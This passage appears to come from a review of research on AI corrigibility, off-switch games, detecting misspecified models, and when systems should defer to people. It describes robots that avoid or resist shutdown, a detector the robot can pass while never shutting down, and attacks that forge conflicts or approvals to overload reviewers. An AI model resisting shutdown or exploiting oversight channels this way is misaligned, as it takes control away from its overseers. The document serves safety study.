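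Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a robot that expects a reward of 54 from continuing has no reason to accept 0 for shutting down. When Carey hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, the person can get at least 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But the faulty robot will take any route that avoids the switch. Rewarding it for shutting down, by as much as it expects from continuing, works only if the detour reduces its reward, because the robot will still take a detour that adds even a trivial amount.

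Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module simple enough to verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module. He invented the numbers in his example, so it shows that deference can fail, but not how often. Still, it is hard to dispute that people need an off switch for cases in which other safeguards have failed, and that uncertainty about values guarantees deference only if the prior and the reward model are sound.

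### Obeying when the model fits badly

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the opposite risk, that a robot obeys too much. If a robot's model is right, inferring a person's preferences from their orders works at least as well as following every order, and better when the person makes mistakes.

In simulations where the robots' models were wrong, robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that followed every order. Robots that lacked features the person cared about obeyed too little, and some would have done better by following every order. It is therefore better for designers to include too many features than too few.

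Milli and colleagues also built a detector for missing features, which relies on some orders making no sense under the robot's model. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, and the robot assumes that the person maximises a weighted sum of the features. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. If the person orders it, they have either made a mistake or care about something that the model omits.

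The robot obeys the first ten orders while it runs the test. It fits weights to each order separately and checks whether those weights would lead it to choose the ordered action. A single order can nearly always be explained by some weights, so if the model is right, the share of orders that match should be close to one. If the share is clearly lower, the robot obeys all later orders. In simulations, this test improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for robots with the right features.

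Carey objects that the detector depends on the robot's own description of the world. Suppose the robot gives two actions the same label and always performs the worse one. Whenever it watches the person choose the better action, it predicts the label correctly, so it passes the test and keeps performing the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down. No check can detect a difference that the representation discards, as with the neural summaries in simulation-based inference.

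*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) said it was debated whether this dependence on uncertainty was a feature or a bug. Later work has made the conditions for deference more explicit. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent that learns a person's values will shut down when it should, but the proof's assumptions include that the person never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what she has observed. Even an agent that shares her goals may resist shutdown if it knows more than she does. For example, if only the agent knows that a warning light is faulty, it may expect her to shut it down for a bad reason. *The Oversight Game* (2025) attributes this result to Garber and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

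Other researchers have stopped relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities to secure deference, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. These proposals seem to answer Carey's objection better than a wider prior does, because their guarantees don't depend on the agent having the right beliefs about human values. But the proofs are about idealised agents, and a developer would still have to train a network that behaves like one. For agents that do rely on uncertainty, *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists overconfidence, an irrational human and a wrong prior among the conditions that weaken deference.

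### A robot arm that notices a push it cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using a physical seven-jointed robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. An ordinary learning robot treats every push as information about the features it knows. If the only feature it knows is its distance from the table, and the person pushes it to keep the cup upright, it may wrongly learn to move closer to the table.

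Their robot first estimates how well its known features explain the push. It works out the smallest push u\* that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u. In the notation of the longer 2020 paper, its confidence is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a weight on the person's effort. The formula assumes that people don't waste effort. For example, let k = 7 and λ = 1, and suppose a sideways push with a squared size of 4 lowers the arm as much as a downward push with a squared size of 1 would have. Then β̂ is 7/6, or about 1.2. If she had pushed almost straight down, with a squared size of 1.1, it would be 35.

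These values mean little by themselves, so Bobu and colleagues calibrated them on recorded pushes from 12 people whose intentions they knew. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and uses that probability to set a weight w between 0 and 1. It then updates its objective by

θ_new = θ_old − αw(Φ_after − Φ_before),

where Φ stands for the features of the planned path before and after the push, and α is the learning rate. An ordinary learner always uses w = 1. If this robot is certain that it can't explain the push, it uses w = 0 and learns nothing.

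Twelve other participants then corrected the arm on four household tasks. On the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that participants were correcting, the final path was significantly closer to the desired one with the new method than with ordinary learning (p = 0.001). On the other two tasks, the methods did not differ (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing.

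The sample was small and young, and ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds. The robot also had only a few features to consider. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations and found a more basic limit. Participants were asked to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a feature that the robot lacked. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was appropriately low. From another, some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop.

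Richer models make such false explanations more likely, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single correction. Bobu and colleagues see no remedy except more, and more varied, data. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people push the robot.

Low confidence does not determine what the robot should do next. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask when a person and robot are working together, or discard the correction and carry on with its task. Their user study tested reduced learning but did not test stopping. Discarding a correction the robot can't explain protects its objective from a bad update, but failing to understand an objection also gives the robot less reason to trust its plan. If the person pushed because the arm was about to hit her, the safe response is to stop.

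### Robots that ask about the gap

Newer systems are designed to find out what they are missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people control the features they attend to and let the others vary. If a person keeps a coffee cup upright in all ten demonstrations but passes a laptop at very different distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

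The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulations in which a demonstrator attends to the feature or ignores it. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then reports which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved its learned objective by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. The objective got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without an explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. The differences are statistically clear but small. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how much a good question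 helps but didn't test whether the robot could find one.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot makes the person's job easier by showing her two paths that differ in the unclear feature, telling her what to look at and asking which she prefers. Both the choice of question and the explanation helped in two simulated tasks and a user study, and they helped most when the robot could ask only a few questions.

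Both systems ask about features already on the robot's list. They resolve uncertainty within the model, whereas the 2018 robot detects that something may lie outside its model but can't describe it. A complete system would need to do both, and it may have to ask an open question when it can't describe the problem.

### From an alarm to a decision

An alarm justifies deferral only if the expected harm of acting is greater than the cost of deferring. If p is the probability that the system's own decision is wrong, C is the cost of an error and c is the cost of deferral, the system should defer when

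p × C > c.

If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $20, the system should defer whenever the probability of an error is above 2%. A p-value is not this probability. The generative predictive p-value, for example, measures how unusual data are under a language model, so an operator would have to learn from past cases how often the model errs at each p-value.

The base rate, meaning how common conflicts are, has a large effect on p. Suppose a system handles a million queries and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, contain a real conflict. If a detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it produces 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.3% of its alarms are true.

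The detector can still be useful. Suppose the system errs on every real conflict and nowhere else. After an alarm, deferral is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 12 times as much as a review. Without an alarm, the chance of an error is about 1 in 9,900, so deferral is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 9,900 times as much as a review. Between these two ratios, the operator should defer only after an alarm. Below both, she should ignore the alarms, and above both, she should review everything.

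The operator can also run a second check before involving anyone. If it is as accurate as the first detector and its errors are independent of the first detector's, both will flag 810 real conflicts and about 100 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the second check misses 90 conflicts that the first detector caught. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two checks based on the same model probably fail on the same inputs.

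Review capacity also constrains deferral. Reviewing 10,890 alarms at five minutes each takes about 900 hours. The false-alarm guarantees for monitors of data streams limit the chance of wrongly reporting a change in the stream, but they don't limit the number of individual queries that someone has to review. *The Oversight Game* treats limited human attention as a separate problem from learning what people want.

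### Choosing a form of deferral

Deferral can mean anything from adding a warning to giving up control. The best form depends on who is available and how much harm a delay would do.

| Response to an alarm | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the conflict and continue | Someone reads the flag before any harm occurs | People learn to ignore frequent false alarms |
| Ask a question | A person is present and the system can name what is unclear | The system may have no concept for what it is missing |
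| Abstain | The user can do without an answer or get it elsewhere | The system also withholds many correct answers |
| Fall back on a simple rule | The rule is safe in this situation | The rule may rest on the same wrong assumption |
| Hand the case to a person | A qualified reviewer has time | The reviewer also makes mistakes |

Flagging a conflict takes the least effort, but language models often don't disclose conflicts, and telling them to abstain often fails when a document is misleading. A fallback rule works without a good explanation or a reviewer, so it suits situations where there is no time to ask. One such rule is to obey every order, as in the system of Milli and colleagues. Another is to stop, and the two rules can conflict when someone gives a dangerous order.

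Handing cases to a person is the most studied form of deferral. In **learning to defer**, a model decides most cases and refers the rest to a person, typically when its confidence is low or a separate model predicts that a person would do better. But low confidence is a poor way to detect conflicts. The vision models that miscounted the legs of altered animals were confident in their answers, so a confidence-based rule would have referred few of their errors.

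*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an alternative in which the person makes every decision and the system chooses only what information she sees. This avoids handing over control, but it saves her less time, and the choice of information still depends on the system's assumptions.

### What happens when people receive the referred cases

Referral systems usually assume that people are equally accurate whatever mix of cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Too Much of the Same*, first examining which cases three referral methods select. In a chest X-ray dataset where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images, the methods referred about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. This is partly desirable, since a model has more trouble with cases it has rarely seen, but it can give reviewers a lopsided mix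 of cases.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of each, and the others saw either 90% smooth galaxies or 90% not smooth. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the others.

People did worse on whichever class was more common. They correctly classified smooth galaxies 79% of the time when these were rare, 72% when the set was balanced and 62% when 90% of the pictures showed them. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to switch to the wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. They may have expected a more even mix.

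Earlier research on airport security and breast cancer screening found the opposite pattern, in which people miss rare targets. It is therefore hard to predict whether a reviewer of conflict alarms would invent conflicts, as the galaxy results suggest, or overlook real ones, as the screening results suggest. In the example with a million queries, only 8.3% of her cases would contain a real conflict, close to the 90–10 split. Telling her what mix to expect, as Pesenti and colleagues propose, takes little effort and might make her less likely to invent conflicts.

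Human error also changes the deferral rule. If the reviewer is wrong with probability q, and her errors cost as much as the system's, deferral is worthwhile only when

(p − q) × C > c.

In the example, the system is wrong on 8.3% of the cases that raise an alarm. A reviewer who was wrong on 25% of them, like the balanced group in the galaxy study, would add errors, so deferring to her would be worse even if her time were free. Doctors reviewing patient records may do far better than members of the public classifying galaxies, but an operator should measure q on referred cases rather than assume it is small.

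How a system hands over a case can also affect q. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people who saw the model's prediction were swayed towards it. This is a particular problem after a conflict alarm, because the prediction relies on the assumption in doubt. Reviewers should probably look at the evidence and form their own view before they see the prediction.

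### Forged evidence

The evidence discussed so far may have been noisy or mistaken, but nobody had manipulated it. An attacker who knows how a system responds to conflicts can create one deliberately.

An attacker could aim to cause needless deferral. Suppose they add 10,000 forged conflicts to the million queries and the detector flags 90% of them. The number of alarms rises from 10,890 to 19,890. If reviewers can still handle only 10,890 and choose cases at random, they reach about 490 of the 900 real conflicts that the detector caught. Nearly half of those conflicts go unreviewed, even though the attacker has not deceived anyone about any fact.

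The attacker could also try to mislead the system into dropping a correct belief. Designs that respond well to genuine but unexpected data can be easier to deceive. A mixture prior, for example, puts little weight on its informative component when the data contradict it strongly enough, so an attacker only has to make the contradiction large.

Deferral offers some protection, because a system that stops to ask has not yet acted on the forgery. But it also creates a new channel for attack, as a variant of the off-switch game shows. Suppose the robot's prior for the value of an action has mean −1 and standard deviation 1. On its own, the robot would switch off. Waiting for a competent person's decision gains 0.083 on average over switching off, because she will approve the action in the few cases where it is good. If an attacker controls the answer and always approves, the robot performs an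 action worth −1 on average. Waiting is therefore worse than switching off if the attacker controls more than 7.7% of the answers.

A forged veto would do less damage in this example, since the robot would just switch off. This suggests that evidence from an unverified source could be enough to pause an action, while permission to take a risky one should require a channel that the attacker cannot easily control, such as a separate login or a search that the system runs itself. Milli and colleagues give an example that needs the same distinction, a car that should obey its owner but not a child who accidentally switches on manual driving.

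Pausing can also cause harm. If an attacker forges a conflict to make a hospital's sepsis model abstain, a patient may be treated too late. A self-driving car cannot safely stop in the middle of a motorway. The designer has to choose a fallback for each situation and assume that an attacker will try to trigger it.

Research on such attacks is at an early stage. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Montreuil and colleagues on the adversarial robustness of learning to defer, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how often forged documents cause deployed language models to defer needlessly. An operator could measure this by planting true and forged contradictions in ordinary requests, then counting how often the system defers, how often it changes a correct answer, and how many real conflicts its reviewers still find.
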